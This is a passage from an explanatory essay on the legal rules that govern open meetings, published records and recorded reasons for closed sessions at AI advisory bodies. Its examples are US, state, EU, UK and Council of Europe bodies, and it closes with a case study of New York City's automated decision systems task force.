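The government also complained that complying with two disclosure laws would be burdensome and that the laws might conflict. McFadden saw no conflict, because FACA already incorporates FOIA's exemptions. FOIA would require the commission to release past records on request, while FACA would require it to publish new ones as it went along.

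EPIC won an order requiring the commission to give timely notice of its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available for inspection and copying. FACA doesn't give members of the public a right to sue, and McFadden dismissed the claims EPIC had brought under general administrative law because the commission wasn't an agency in the older sense. EPIC succeeded by an unusual route, asking for a writ of mandamus, which compels an official to carry out a clear legal duty. A plaintiff has to show a "clear and indisputable right" to the writ, so a case would be harder to win if it were doubtful that FACA applied. Other judges also don't have to follow the ruling, because it came from a district court.

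The commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020, seven weeks after the ruling and 16 months after its first closed meeting. After a series of public meetings, it approved its final report on 1 March 2021 and disbanded that October.

Much of what the public knows about the closed meetings comes from the FOIA releases, which EPIC posted online with summaries. By the end of February 2021 the commission had released 14 batches, nearly all with an index of redactions. Materials for the first three plenary meetings came out on 30 April 2020, along with the first records of the working groups' private meetings.

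One batch of records contained an internal report on Chinese surveillance that described the consequences as "draconian", but also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI and street cameras "good infrastructure for smart cities". In another batch, an outside party's presentation recommended AI tools for screening job applicants and proposed training AI with data from "sociometers", wearable devices that record how much people talk face to face and how close they are to one another. The records also included emails about a footnote in the commission's interim report that sharply criticised the EU's data protection law, but the commission had redacted the senders' names.

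EPIC had its own views on AI policy and chose what to highlight, so its summaries may make the files sound more alarming than they were. A paper in the commission's files doesn't show that any member agreed with it. An observer at the meeting could have heard how members reacted.

The commission also released its first records only after publishing its interim report, so nobody could use them to influence that report. The public meetings did come before the final report. EPIC urged the commission to recommend binding limits on the use of AI. The commission didn't, but it did recommend mandatory risk assessments and an independent auditor for AI systems. It is hard to tell whether the public meetings affected either outcome.

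### The White House AI task force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) also lists Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office as members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles.

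AP does not mention a statute or executive order behind the task force. There may be one, but it would matter little under FACA, because the second condition covers any group the president "established". The charter matters more, since it could define who is a member and what they may decide. The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI.

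Gold's outlet, Semafor, was the first to receive the announcement of what the task force had agreed. Under FACA, everyone would have learned of the meeting at the same time, before it took place.

The White House described fairly specific plans. Besides the risk report from the president's science advisers, NDTV lists a system for AI companies to warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues" and a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael will build the warning system and Clayton will run a working group with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, on the companies' voluntary accord.

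The White House also said that the task force hadn't discussed any new laws or rules. This was probably the most important statement for anyone worried about AI, and outsiders can't check it without minutes. Perhaps nobody raised the subject, or perhaps someone raised it briefly, the others dismissed it, and whoever wrote the account didn't count that as a discussion.

The statement on the meeting with six companies on 3 December has a similar weakness. CNA quoted the White House as saying that officials and companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries affecting cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This wording does not make clear whether the companies had reached that view themselves or only listened while officials repeated it.

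FACA almost certainly doesn't apply to the task force itself. It meets the first two conditions, as a "task force" that the president established. The third is less certain, because the group seems to be coordinating agencies and building a reporting system as well as giving advice. But it fails the fourth, because every member named so far is a federal official. If the charter gave a full seat to a company executive or an academic, the answer could change.

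A committee made up wholly of federal officials can stay exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) even if company representatives attend its meetings. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney led an energy policy group made up of officials, and two campaign groups claimed that energy lobbyists had taken part so heavily that they were effectively members. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument in *In re Cheney* (2005). It held that a presidential committee still consists wholly of federal officials if the president has given nobody else a vote or, where the committee works by consensus, a veto. The court thought Congress couldn't have meant the law to reach further into the president's own consultations. Under this test, FACA doesn't apply even if an outsider attends every meeting and perhaps shapes every decision.

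The companies might instead count as an advisory committee of their own. The judges in the Clinton health care case said that FACA would seem to cover a limited number of private citizens whom the government brings together "to give publicized advice as a group". The December meeting doesn't fit this description well because, according to the White House, it was about how the companies would carry out commitments they had already made. Officials can discuss that with companies without asking for collective advice.

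Later meetings might come closer to being covered by the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). The executives have pledged to meet regularly to agree on best practices, and the White House has said that the task force will consult AI companies, consumer groups and civil liberties advocates. FACA would probably apply if the task force set up a standing panel of companies and asked it for joint recommendations, but probably not if it only listened to a group that the companies ran, because the Supreme Court has read the word "utilized" in the act narrowly. In 1989 it held that the act didn't cover an American Bar Association committee that had long advised the Justice Department on judicial nominees.

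FOIA may not help much either. In the EPIC case, the US District Court for the District of Columbia explained that FOIA reaches a White House unit only if the unit has substantial independent authority. A group that reports to the president and the chief of staff may not have that authority. People can still ask the FTC or the Pentagon for records that those agencies hold. However, in another case about Cheney's energy group, an appeals court ruled that documents created by Energy Department staff on loan to the group belonged to the group, not the department. The same could be true of staff on loan to the Super Intelligence Force, so whether FOIA covers a memo may depend on which office the official was working for when writing it.

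### The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology

The task force has passed some of its work to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which FACA does cover, by asking it for a risk report. PCAST will assess risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability".

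Trump re-established PCAST by executive order in January 2025 to advise him on American leadership in science and technology (Zeitzer, 2026, *White House Announces New Members of President’s Council on Science and Technology*). Its members are volunteers from outside the federal government. It therefore meets all four conditions. In 2024, the Department of Energy announced an open five-hour PCAST meeting with a livestream and stated that FACA required the notice (*President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)*, 2024).

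The council's minutes from that period are much more informative than a readout. PCAST (2024) listed 28 members by name in its minutes for 22 May 2024, including executives from AMD, Nvidia and Microsoft. The Microsoft member, Eric Horvitz, had also served on the AI commission that EPIC sued. PCAST (2024) also attributed remarks to named speakers in its minutes for the public meeting on 23 April. For example, the mathematician Terence Tao described how scientists had used AI to predict millions of stable new materials, but said that making and testing them was expensive.

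In February 2026, a year after the new executive order, 25 Members of Congress (2026) complained in a letter to PCAST's co-chairs, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, that there were "no recent public records" of the council's progress or membership. They said the latest material on the White House science office's website dated from 2021, and asked for a report on the council's members, initiatives, achievements and planned meetings. All 25 were Democrats, and most of the letter argued against cuts to research funding, but the complaint about records was specific and easy to check.

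The 2024 minutes were in the National Archives' copy of the Biden White House website, where most people would not look for a current council's records. FACA may not have required easier access, because its duty to make documents available lasts only "until the advisory committee ceases to exist". If the 2025 council is legally a new committee, it may have no duty to keep its predecessor's records on its own site.

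The records may also be missing because there were no new meetings, rather than because the council withheld them. The White House announced the first 13 members on 25 March 2026, 14 months after the executive order and five weeks after the letter, and the council couldn't meet without members.

The announcement gave the members of Congress the names they had asked for. Almost all of the 13 people named are current or former chief executives of major technology companies, according to Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*. They will help write a report on the risks of AI, including whether companies can control their models and who should be accountable for them. Their backgrounds are a good reason to want minutes that attribute remarks to members, as the 2024 minutes did. This doesn't mean the report will be biased, and people who have run such companies know things that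 academics don't.

Even full compliance with FACA would leave some of the drafting private. Federal rules generally let a subcommittee meet in private if it reports only to its parent committee. The government has also argued that the act doesn't cover staff papers that members never directly considered, and McFadden left this question open. PCAST could therefore have a subcommittee draft the report privately, then discuss the draft at one public meeting. The public would see the full council's debate, but might not see what the subcommittee had already removed.

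### State councils and European bodies

Some state laws cover more bodies than FACA because they apply based on what a body does and don't exclude groups made up of officials. North Carolina's open meetings law covers any appointed state council or committee that has at least two members and an advisory, administrative or policy-making role. It exempts meetings held solely among a public body's professional staff, but has no general exclusion like FACA's for groups of government employees. The governor created the state's AI Leadership Council by executive order, and the public could listen to its January 2026 meeting.

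The same law probably covers the four subcommittees the council split into that day, since each was a committee with an advisory role. If so, the public should have been able to listen to those meetings too, unless there was a legal ground for closing them. North Carolina also requires a public body to keep a general account of each closed session, detailed enough for someone who wasn't there to reasonably understand what happened.

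In California, an advisory committee created by a state board generally comes under the open-meeting law if it has three or more members. A board can therefore ask two of its members to work out a difficult AI rule in private, but the full board must still debate and adopt the result in public.

Georgia's law sets an unusually short deadline. Within two business days of a meeting, a public agency must make available a list of the members present and a summary of the subjects they acted on. It is less clear whether the state's AI Advisory Council counts as an agency under this law, because it only advises. If it does, the public should be able to find out within days what the council acted on, as well as what was on its slides.

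European and British rules mostly give the public a right to see documents rather than to attend meetings. The EU's treaties require the European Parliament to meet in public, and the Council, which is made up of national ministers, to do so when it debates and votes on laws. They do not require this of advisory bodies such as the European AI Board. The Board's duty to publish agendas and minutes comes from its own rules of procedure, which it can amend.

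In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers records held by most public authorities, while the Public Bodies (Admission to Meetings) Act 1960 applies only to the types of body it lists, such as parish councils and health trusts. An advisory panel set up by a central government department generally isn't on the list. The Government Digital Service could therefore hold the first meeting of its AI panel in private and choose to publish only a five-paragraph account of it.

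## What a recorded reason for closing a session must say

Open-meeting laws usually let a body close its meetings for some subjects, so it matters a lot what the body must record when it does. Bodies often don't record their full reasons.

A bare citation only identifies a legal exemption. If an agenda says only "closed session, exemption 4" beside an item, a reader can look up the exemption and learn that the body expects to hear trade secrets, but not whose secrets they are or why the whole item has to be private. The reader therefore has no specific claim to dispute.

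A body may also produce its reasons only after someone complains. Those reasons may be good, but they don't show what the decision-makers had in mind at the time, and a lawyer who has read the complaint will naturally write reasons that answer it. Courts can refuse to consider them. In 2023 the Council of the EU withheld two papers on migration laws and gave one paragraph of explanation. In court, the French government added that one paper contained sensitive security information about Eurodac, an EU biometric database, and that hostile actors might use the papers to wreck the negotiations. In *Emilio De Capitani v Council of the European Union* (2025), the EU General Court disregarded these arguments because the Council hadn't put them in its decision.

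### The Government in the Sunshine Act

The US Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 has an unusually detailed procedure for closing a meeting. It applies to federal agencies run by a group of members, most of whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. There are about 50 of them, including the Federal Trade Commission, according to ACUS's *Government in the Sunshine Act*. (ACUS is the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work.)

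An agency may close part of a meeting only under one of ten exemptions, which cover discussions likely to cause problems such as disclosing classified information, trade secrets or details of a law enforcement investigation. The tenth covers subpoenas and lawsuits, so an agency could use it to close a discussion of whether to subpoena an AI company. An agency does not have to use an exemption, and it can decide that the public interest requires an open meeting.

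None of the Sunshine Act's exemptions protects deliberation itself. The Freedom of Information Act has an exemption for internal memoranda, but Congress left it out of the Sunshine Act because, as ACUS explains, it wanted to open discussion among an agency's members to the public as much as possible. The nearest substitute is exemption 9(B), which covers information whose early release would "significantly frustrate implementation of a proposed agency action". In 1982 an appeals court held that this exemption didn't cover the nuclear regulator's budget discussions. In 1989 a district court held, in a case about an advisory committee, that it couldn't justify closing a meeting so that members could speak candidly. An agency that wants to close a meeting therefore has to identify a harm beyond the awkwardness of arguing in public.

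Suppose a five-member agency wants to hear about an AI company's unpublished training methods in a closed session. According to EPIC's *Text of the Government in the Sunshine Act*, a majority of the entire membership must vote to close the session, so if only three of the five are available, all three have to agree. Nobody can vote by proxy. One vote can cover a series of meetings on the same matter within 30 days, but otherwise the members must vote on each meeting separately.

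Within a day of the vote, the agency must publish how each member voted, "a full written explanation" of the closure, and a list of everyone it expects to attend, with their affiliations. For an AI body, the list could be as useful as the explanation, since it would show which companies were expected to attend. The agency can omit exempt information from these documents, so the explanation may not be full. The agency must also announce the meeting's time, place and subject at least a week ahead, unless a majority votes that the business can't wait.

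The agency's chief legal officer must then publicly certify that the agency may close the meeting, and list each exemption that applies. This makes one identifiable person responsible for the legal opinion, but it isn't an independent check because the officer works for the agency.

The agency must make a complete transcript or recording of the closed part of the meeting. Detailed minutes are enough when the subject is bank supervision, information that could lead to financial speculation, or litigation and similar proceedings. The minutes must describe every view expressed and the reasons for any action. The agency must promptly publish whatever isn't exempt and keep the full version for at least two years.

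A court can check the agency's reasons for closing a meeting against the transcript. Anyone can sue before the meeting or within 60 days after it, and the agency has to justify the closure. The judge may read the transcript in private and order the agency to release any part it had no right to withhold.

A judge hearing a suit of this kind can't overturn what the agency decided in the closed meeting. Courts have more room to do so in another type of case, but ACUS reports that no court has ever reversed an agency's action for breaking the Sunshine Act. An appeals court also held in 1986 that courts will not second-guess an agency's choice to close an exempt meeting that it could have opened in the public interest.

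An agency can avoid these requirements by not holding a meeting. The Supreme Court decided in 1984 that members who gather only to receive information aren't holding a meeting, and lower courts have let members vote in writing on papers that staff circulate. Agencies that could close most of their meetings under certain exemptions, including the one for trade secrets, can also adopt a rule that lets them vote to close a session when it begins, and then they don't need to publish a written explanation.

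### FACA's written determination

Advisory committees under FACA can close a meeting on the same ten grounds, but the procedure is much simpler. According to U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022), the president or the head of the agency that the committee advises decides and gives written reasons, without a vote by the members. The person who will receive the advice therefore also decides whether the public may hear the committee discuss it.

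Under the regulations in eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), the federal officer assigned to the committee sends the agency head a request that cites the exemption. If the agency head agrees, the agency issues a written determination and must give a copy to anyone who asks. A Federal Register notice published at least seven days before the meeting must give both the exemption and the reasons for the closure. This rule applied to NIST's partly closed meeting in June 2026, and would apply if the president's science council closed a session on AI risks.

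The regulations don't say how specific the reasons must be, and an agency could try to give only a paraphrase of the exemption. Some agencies have stricter rules. At the Food and Drug Administration, the officer must specify which matters the committee will discuss in private and why, and the agency can't close an entire meeting, according to CustomsMobile's *Determination to close portions of advisory committee meetings*. An AI committee could adopt the same rule without a change in the law.

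The General Services Administration, which oversees advisory committees, loosened the government-wide rules in December 2025. The changes were part of its *Federal Management Regulation* (2025), a package meant to fit the administration's "deregulatory priorities". The older text, in Chan Robles' *Advisory Committee Meeting and Recordkeeping Procedures*, required 15 days' notice in ordinary cases and required the officer to seek a review by the agency's general counsel. The current text has neither requirement. Agencies can still consult their lawyers, but outsiders have half as long to object before the meeting.

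An advisory committee must keep detailed minutes of its closed sessions, which the chair must certify within 90 days, and publish a report on its activities at least once a year. It doesn't have to make a transcript. FACA doesn't create a right to sue, and the regulations state that they don't create one either. Someone who doubts the reasons for closing an advisory meeting is therefore in a much weaker position than someone challenging a regulator under the Sunshine Act.

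### British resolutions and European refusals

The British law is older and requires less. Under the *Public Bodies (Admission to Meetings) Act 1960*, a body can exclude the public by resolution when publicity would be "prejudicial to the public interest" because of the confidential nature of the business or "other special reasons stated in the resolution". The wording leaves it unclear whether a body that relies on confidentiality must explain why the business is confidential or can simply declare that it is.

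The Act also lets a body treat the need to hear advice from outsiders as a special reason, whatever the advice is about. A health trust that invited an AI supplier to advise its board could probably exclude the public on that ground alone. A body can't avoid the rules by turning itself into a committee for part of a meeting, because the Act treats that part as the same meeting. But the section on closure doesn't require a transcript or a lawyer's certificate, and it provides no appeal, so an objector would have to use ordinary judicial review.

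The EU courts have been far more demanding about what counts as a reason, though their cases are about access to documents, not admission to meetings.

In April 2015 Emilio De Capitani asked the European Parliament for tables from trilogues, the private negotiations in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle most EU laws. The tables had a column for each institution's position and a fourth for provisional compromises or the Council's first responses. Parliament released five tables in full but withheld the fourth column of two others, both about a law on the police agency Europol. It argued that police cooperation was a very sensitive area, that disclosure would expose the negotiators to public pressure and damage trust, and that the secrecy was temporary.

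The EU General Court rejected these arguments in *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018). An institution has to explain how disclosure could "specifically and actually" harm a protected interest, and the risk must be "reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical". The sensitivity of the field isn't enough, because that would exempt a whole area of law from openness. The judges had also read the two withheld columns, which contained general rules about how to run the agency and several empty boxes. Public pressure can justify secrecy only if there is evidence that it is real and likely to have a substantial effect on the decision. The court also rejected the argument that the secrecy was temporary, because trilogues lasted seven to twelve months on average and Parliament could have made the same argument about every one of them.

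This last objection gives a quick way to test any statement of reasons, which is to ask whether the body could use the same words to close a completely different meeting. The EU General Court applied this test again in the migration case, where the Council's paragraph would have fitted any paper in which governments commented on a sensitive law. The Council said it had kept the explanation short to avoid revealing what it wanted to protect, but the judges read the papers and concluded that it could have described their contents and context without giving away any government's position.

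The court accepts that institutions may withhold even legislative documents in justified cases, and it doesn't require them to prove the harm. The decision only needs to contain concrete points from which a reader can infer the risk.

The bigger weakness is delay. De Capitani won both cases, but too late to help anyone influence the laws in question. In the Europol case, Parliament refused his request in July 2015 and the court ruled in March 2018, after the new law had passed. In the migration case, the Council refused in July 2023, the laws passed in May 2024 and the court ruled in October 2025. The rulings do make it harder for an institution to use the same excuses again.

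The same access rules apply to the European AI Board, so someone who requested passages that officials cut from its minutes could demand a proper explanation. But the Board only advises, and the court has put the most weight on openness when the EU is making laws.

### Six parts of an adequate reason

Together, these laws suggest that a statement of reasons should cover which item is closed, what harm is feared, why a partial closure would not be enough, who decided, when the closure ends, and who can review it, though no single law requires all six.

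| Part | Sunshine Act | FACA | UK 1960 Act | EU access rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Subject in the public notice | Topics in the public notice | No express duty to identify it | A description of the document, as far as is safe |
| Harm | One of ten exemptions, with a full explanation | One of ten exemptions, with reasons | Confidential business or a stated special reason | A specific and foreseeable harm |
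| Partial closure | Only exempt portions may close | Only exempt portions may close | Whole or part, with no duty to explain the choice | Partial release where possible |
| Who decided | Members, by recorded vote | President or agency head | The body, by resolution | The institution that refused |
| End | No date required | No date required | No date required | No date required in the refusal |
| Review | Anyone can sue | No right to sue under the act | No special appeal | EU courts |

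None of these laws requires the recorded reason to include an end date for the secrecy, though adding one would take a body little effort. In the 1986 case, the appeals court accepted that the need for confidentiality could continue after the proceedings that the agency had met to discuss. If a body can't predict when that need will end, it can at least record a date for reviewing it.

The advisory board from the earlier hospital example could cover all six parts in a short paragraph. Suppose that testers have found a way to tamper with the AI model that sorts emergency patients:

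> Under item 4, the security test of the triage model, we will hear in private how the testers changed patients' urgency scores, because the supplier has not yet repaired the fault and others could copy the method. We will discuss the overall result and take our decision in public. Dr Lind, Professor Tan and the chair voted for the private session, and Mr Okoro voted against it. We will publish the minutes of the private part once the supplier has repaired the fault, and will review the closure on 1 June if it has not. Anyone may ask the ministry's information officer to reconsider.

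An attacker would learn from the recorded reason that a fault exists, but not how to exploit it. The board might reasonably want to hide the fault's existence for a few weeks. A patients' group would learn enough to ask why the hospitals were still using the model.

### The Homeland Security AI board

The US Department of Homeland Security gave much less explanation when it set up an AI board in April 2024. According to the department's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), the board would advise the Secretary on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure. The Secretary would chair the board, which could have up to 35 members, including experts from companies and universities.

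The notice explains the board's exemption from FACA in one sentence, which appears twice. The Secretary exempted the board "in recognition of the sensitive nature of the subject matter involved".

This sentence identifies who decided. It also has a legal basis, because the notice cites a section of the Homeland Security Act. The department wasn't using FACA's closure procedure, so it didn't need one of the ten exemptions. But the sentence covers none of the other five parts. It applies to every meeting the board might hold and doesn't specify any harm. The notice allows the Secretary to extend the board every two years without having to reconsider the exemption, and it mentions nobody who could review that exemption.

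The biggest omission is an explanation of why closing only part of a meeting wouldn't have worked. FACA already allowed the department to close the parts that dealt with classified information or trade secrets. The board's work included "threat mitigation guidance" and "guardrails" for the companies that run infrastructure, and much of that advice would be useless unless the companies could read it. The department could have closed only the sensitive discussions, such as how attackers might use AI to shut down a power station.

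The department could have made a better case for the exemption than the one in the notice. Details of weaknesses in a power grid can be dangerous without being classified, and they may not fit neatly into any of the ten exemptions. Companies might also have refused to discuss their failures in a body whose papers were open to inspection. The department could have made both points in two more sentences, and outsiders could then have asked whether these problems affected every item on every agenda.

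The members also represented their organisations rather than serving as temporary government employees, who must follow federal conflict-of-interest laws. When members can speak for their employers, the public has more reason to want to know what they asked for.

The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) ended the board on 7 March 2025, after less than a year, along with seven other bodies, including one on data privacy and one on cyber investigations. The department's one stated reason for ending all eight was that doing so was in its "best interest" under a presidential order to cut bureaucracy. FACA would have required the board to keep detailed minutes of every meeting, open or closed, but the board was exempt, so people who want to know what it advised have to ask for whatever records the department happened to keep.

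### The Council of Europe's drafting group

The Council of Europe's AI committee left a much better account of why it kept observers out of its treaty drafting. In September 2022 it set up a drafting group made up only of governments and others that might later sign the treaty. Six observer organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association, objected in a letter. The committee discussed the letter in January 2023, and the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023) devotes ten numbered paragraphs to the dispute.

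The observers complained of "having been excluded" and asked to join the drafting group, or at least to watch it work. Four member states supported closer observation, though the report doesn't identify them.

The chair, Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, replied that the committee had already settled the matter, but he invited the voting members to reconsider. He said that the organisation normally involved outside groups in its treaty negotiations, but that this didn't mean opening every step to everyone. He added that civil society, academics and industry had taken a large part in the preparatory work from 2019 to 2021, and that the latest draft reflected observers' comments.

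He then proposed a procedure to make up for the exclusion. The full committee, with observers present, would meet before and after each drafting session. Observers could propose wording for the drafters to consider. Within a few days of each drafting session, observers would receive the new text and the reasons for the changes, and could comment again. The committee took note of the concerns, kept its earlier decision and endorsed this procedure.

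The observers would benefit from being able to propose wording before every session. A silent seat in the drafting group would have let them hear the arguments but not propose wording. They would also get a written reason for each change, but it needn't reveal which government wanted the change or what that government gave up in return. Without knowing who weakened a clause, a campaign group wouldn't know whom to lobby.

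The procedure also depended on papers arriving in good time. At the January meeting, Schneider apologised that the revised draft had reached the committee late, since its authors had finished it only the week before. Nobody had to comment on its substance yet, but the next full meeting was less than three weeks away. The committee asked its secretariat to send documents well in advance in future.

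The report includes some of the six parts. It identifies the item as the drafting of the treaty and shows that the committee made the decision, but it records no vote. The compensating procedure partly addresses the question of partial closure and gives observers the text within days, but the report sets no date for releasing the discussions.

The report doesn't identify any harm. Schneider referred to "long-established practices of intergovernmental cooperation", but that governments usually negotiate in private doesn't explain what would go wrong if six organisations listened. It is sensible to let only potential parties draft a treaty, since they will have to obey it, but that isn't a reason to stop others from watching. He could have argued that governments would be slower to make concessions in front of campaigners, and the observers could then have asked for evidence.

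The report also doesn't address the complaint by CAIDP, one of the six organisations, that non-member states were behind the exclusion. If they were, the committee's recorded reasons left out the real reason. But the report gives critics far more detail than the Homeland Security notice did. They can use it to compare the promised procedure with what happened, and to ask the four sympathetic governments to come forward.

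However, they had no independent body to appeal to. The report mentions no outside review, and in its account only the committee that had imposed the exclusion reconsidered it, at a meeting where the observers could speak but not vote.

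## The argument for publishing the record

Open-meeting laws put the burden on whoever wants to close a session, which makes sense only if outsiders should normally be able to find out what happened in it. The argument that they should has four premises:

1. People affected by a decision are entitled to the reasons for it.
2. A published record lets them detect capture, neglect and error.
3. Officials act differently when others can detect these faults.
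4. No less intrusive measure works as well.

(Capture means that a body has come to serve an interest it should be supervising, such as the companies it regulates.)

Few people would dispute the entitlement to reasons, but a regulator can give reasons without publishing minutes. The case for publishing the discussions depends on the claim that doing so allows detection in a way that a statement of reasons can't.

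### Classic statements

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham made the argument from detection in his *Essay on Political Tactics*, begun around the time of the French Revolution. He thought members of an assembly would do their duty more reliably if they expected the public to judge them. He wanted the assembly to publish every motion, the arguments for and against it, the result, the number and names of the voters on each side, and the documents behind the decision. The California privacy board's July 2025 meeting came close to this standard. Bentham accepted secrecy where publicity would help an enemy or needlessly hurt innocent people.

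In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could succeed only while it stayed secret. This test is a thought experiment and doesn't require actual publication, but it works well on rules for closing meetings. A board could announce that it discusses unrepaired security faults in private and the rule would still serve its purpose, but a rule of closing meetings whenever the discussion might embarrass a member's employer would be hard to maintain once announced. Kant recognized that passing the test doesn't make a policy just, because someone with enough power has no need to hide bad intentions.

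In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue that officials owe citizens a justification for the decisions that bind them, and must give it in public so that citizens can challenge it. They allow some secrecy, as long as citizens can openly debate whether that kind of secrecy is justified. Their argument supports recording the reasons for a closed session more directly than it supports keeping a transcript of an open one.

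Of these writers, only Bentham asks for something like full minutes. His argument is partly a prediction about how people behave, so it needs evidence.

### The New York task force

New York City's task force on automated decisions is a good test of whether outsiders need a record to detect neglect. It worked for 18 months and kept most of its deliberations private. When it ended, a member and the city gave contradictory accounts of what had happened.

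It concerned software that city agencies use to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them, such as which schools pupils attend. As Richardson (2019) recounts in *Confronting Black Boxes*, the first version of the bill, from August 2017, would have made agencies publish their source code. A later draft would have made the mayor list every such system. The version that the City Council passed in December, 47 to 0, dropped both requirements and created only a task force.

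The law called for recommendations on which systems should come under new procedures, how people could get an explanation of a decision, how to tell whether a system affected some groups disproportionately, what to do about the harm if it did, what information to publish, and whether the city could archive its systems. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) noted in its final report that agencies didn't have to follow its recommendations. The law also didn't require agencies to disclose information that was proprietary or could interfere with police work.

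The mayor announced the members in May 2018. City officials chaired the group, and its members came from agencies such as the police and education departments, and from universities and campaign groups. Its website appeared that November with a short description and a contact form. The city added the full list of members in February 2019, after members from outside government asked why the site contained so little.

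The task force was nearly 11 months into its term and still hadn't held a public meeting when the City Council's technology committee questioned its chairs on 4 April 2019. The chairs admitted that members had not agreed on what counted as an automated decision system and had not examined any that New York used. The city didn't plan to give members or the public a list of its systems. A member from outside government testified that the city was reluctant to share such information and asked the Council to help.

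This hearing supports the detection premise, because it was an open meeting with a transcript. In one session, councillors and the public learned more about the task force's progress than they had from its website in five months. But it also shows that outsiders can detect neglect without minutes if another body has the authority to ask questions and members are willing to complain. Neither condition is always met. The European AI Board's confidentiality rule, for example, would make it risky for a member to testify in the same way.

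The task force then held two public forums, on 30 April and 30 May, with livestreams and published transcripts. Richardson writes that the two hours of expert testimony at the first forum went as planned, but the hour for public comments ended 30 minutes early without explanation. People had begun to ask about public education and whether the report would discuss any real systems. At the second forum, it emerged that members disagreed about a checklist the task force had just published for deciding whether a tool counted as an automated decision system. Outsiders would probably not have learned of that disagreement from the checklist itself.

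### Two official accounts and a shadow report

The city's second official account, after the chairs' testimony in April, was the task force's report of November 2019. Its chapter on process mentions "over a dozen formal meetings" and several dozen working meetings but doesn't date them. It also reports seven public meetings but describes two forums and six community sessions, a total of eight.

Richardson counts only three community meetings, in Queens, Staten Island and the Bronx. Most of the difference arises because the city's six sessions also include a meeting with a tenants' association, which Richardson lists separately, and two sessions at a youth event. Richardson adds that the task force never put the three meetings on its website. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019) likewise found no transcripts or notes of any public meeting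 after the forums. With a dated list of meetings, readers could quickly have settled the count.

Richardson's report was a "shadow report", meaning an outside group's review of a process that a government is also reporting on. The AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, published it two weeks after the official version. The report reconstructs the history from letters, testimony, press coverage, and transcripts of the Council hearing and the forums. It has its own gaps and errors. For example, the timeline suggests that the community meetings began on 8 July, but the narrative dates the first to 18 July. Without the task force's records, the contributors could describe the private meetings only in outline.

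The shadow report's contributors weren't neutral either. Meredith Whittaker, AI Now's co-founder, sat on the task force and endorsed the report, and the institute had campaigned for more disclosure throughout. Whittaker's position may have helped the contributors know what to look for, but it also put them on one side of the dispute.

The most important disagreement is over whether task force members ever saw real systems. Whittaker said in WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019) that the city had stonewalled requests for basic information, and that the report "could have been written without a task force convened". According to Richardson, many agencies refused to cooperate or gave selective information about one system. But Laura Feyer, a city spokeswoman, said in MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* that the task force had reviewed specific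 examples from transportation, policing, education and emergency management.

Both sides could be telling the truth. The members might have seen the examples after April, or the city might have counted a general briefing as a review when a computer scientist who wanted to see test results would not. Minutes could have shown what each agency presented, what members asked for, and what the agency said when it refused.

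A smaller dispute shows how a missing record can favour whoever runs the meetings. Albert Fox Cahn, director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, had attended some meetings and wrote that requests for information met with delays and finally "outright denials". In Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn*, a city spokesman replied that Cahn had attended only three of several dozen meetings and other events, and had misrepresented the facts. If the city was right, that is a fair reason to give Cahn's account less weight, but the city hadn't published the attendance count it relied on.

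### The city's defence

The city had a reasonable case. Nobody in the country had set up a task force like this before. The legal definition covered any computer algorithm that helped someone make a decision, so a complete list might have included spreadsheets and simple office tools. The task force complained in its report that the definition covered a "potentially unmanageable number" of systems. The Council had also removed the list from the bill, so officials could reasonably read the law as asking for criteria rather than an inventory.

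Richardson replies that no official had said at the time that an inventory was outside the task force's remit. Whittaker defended the broad definition, arguing that a spreadsheet should count if an agency used it for something important, such as deciding who gets benefits. This is a sensible way to narrow the list, but someone has to find out what the agencies use their spreadsheets for.

Speaking for the city, Feyer also said in PoliticsNY's *“Shadow Report” Clashes With City Algorithms Report* that staff had documented every public comment and included it in the material members discussed. Feyer added that 19 of the 20 members and chairs supported the final report. The task force collected more than 400 recommendations from the public, experts and its own members.

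Nineteen out of 20 is strong support, which makes it harder to argue that officials simply overruled the outside experts. But the report says that reaching consensus sometimes meant "adopting more generalized recommendations over alternatives with greater specificity". Readers can't tell why members dropped the more specific proposals. The police department might have blocked a proposal that 15 members wanted, or the outside experts might have disagreed among themselves.

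### What minutes would have changed

Minutes would have been most useful early on. The task force began meeting in the summer of 2018 and spent much of that autumn and winter on the definition. If it had published minutes within three months of each meeting, the Council could have learned before the end of 2018 that members were asking for examples and not getting them. The Council would then have had almost a year to intervene. When it held its hearing, just over seven months were left.

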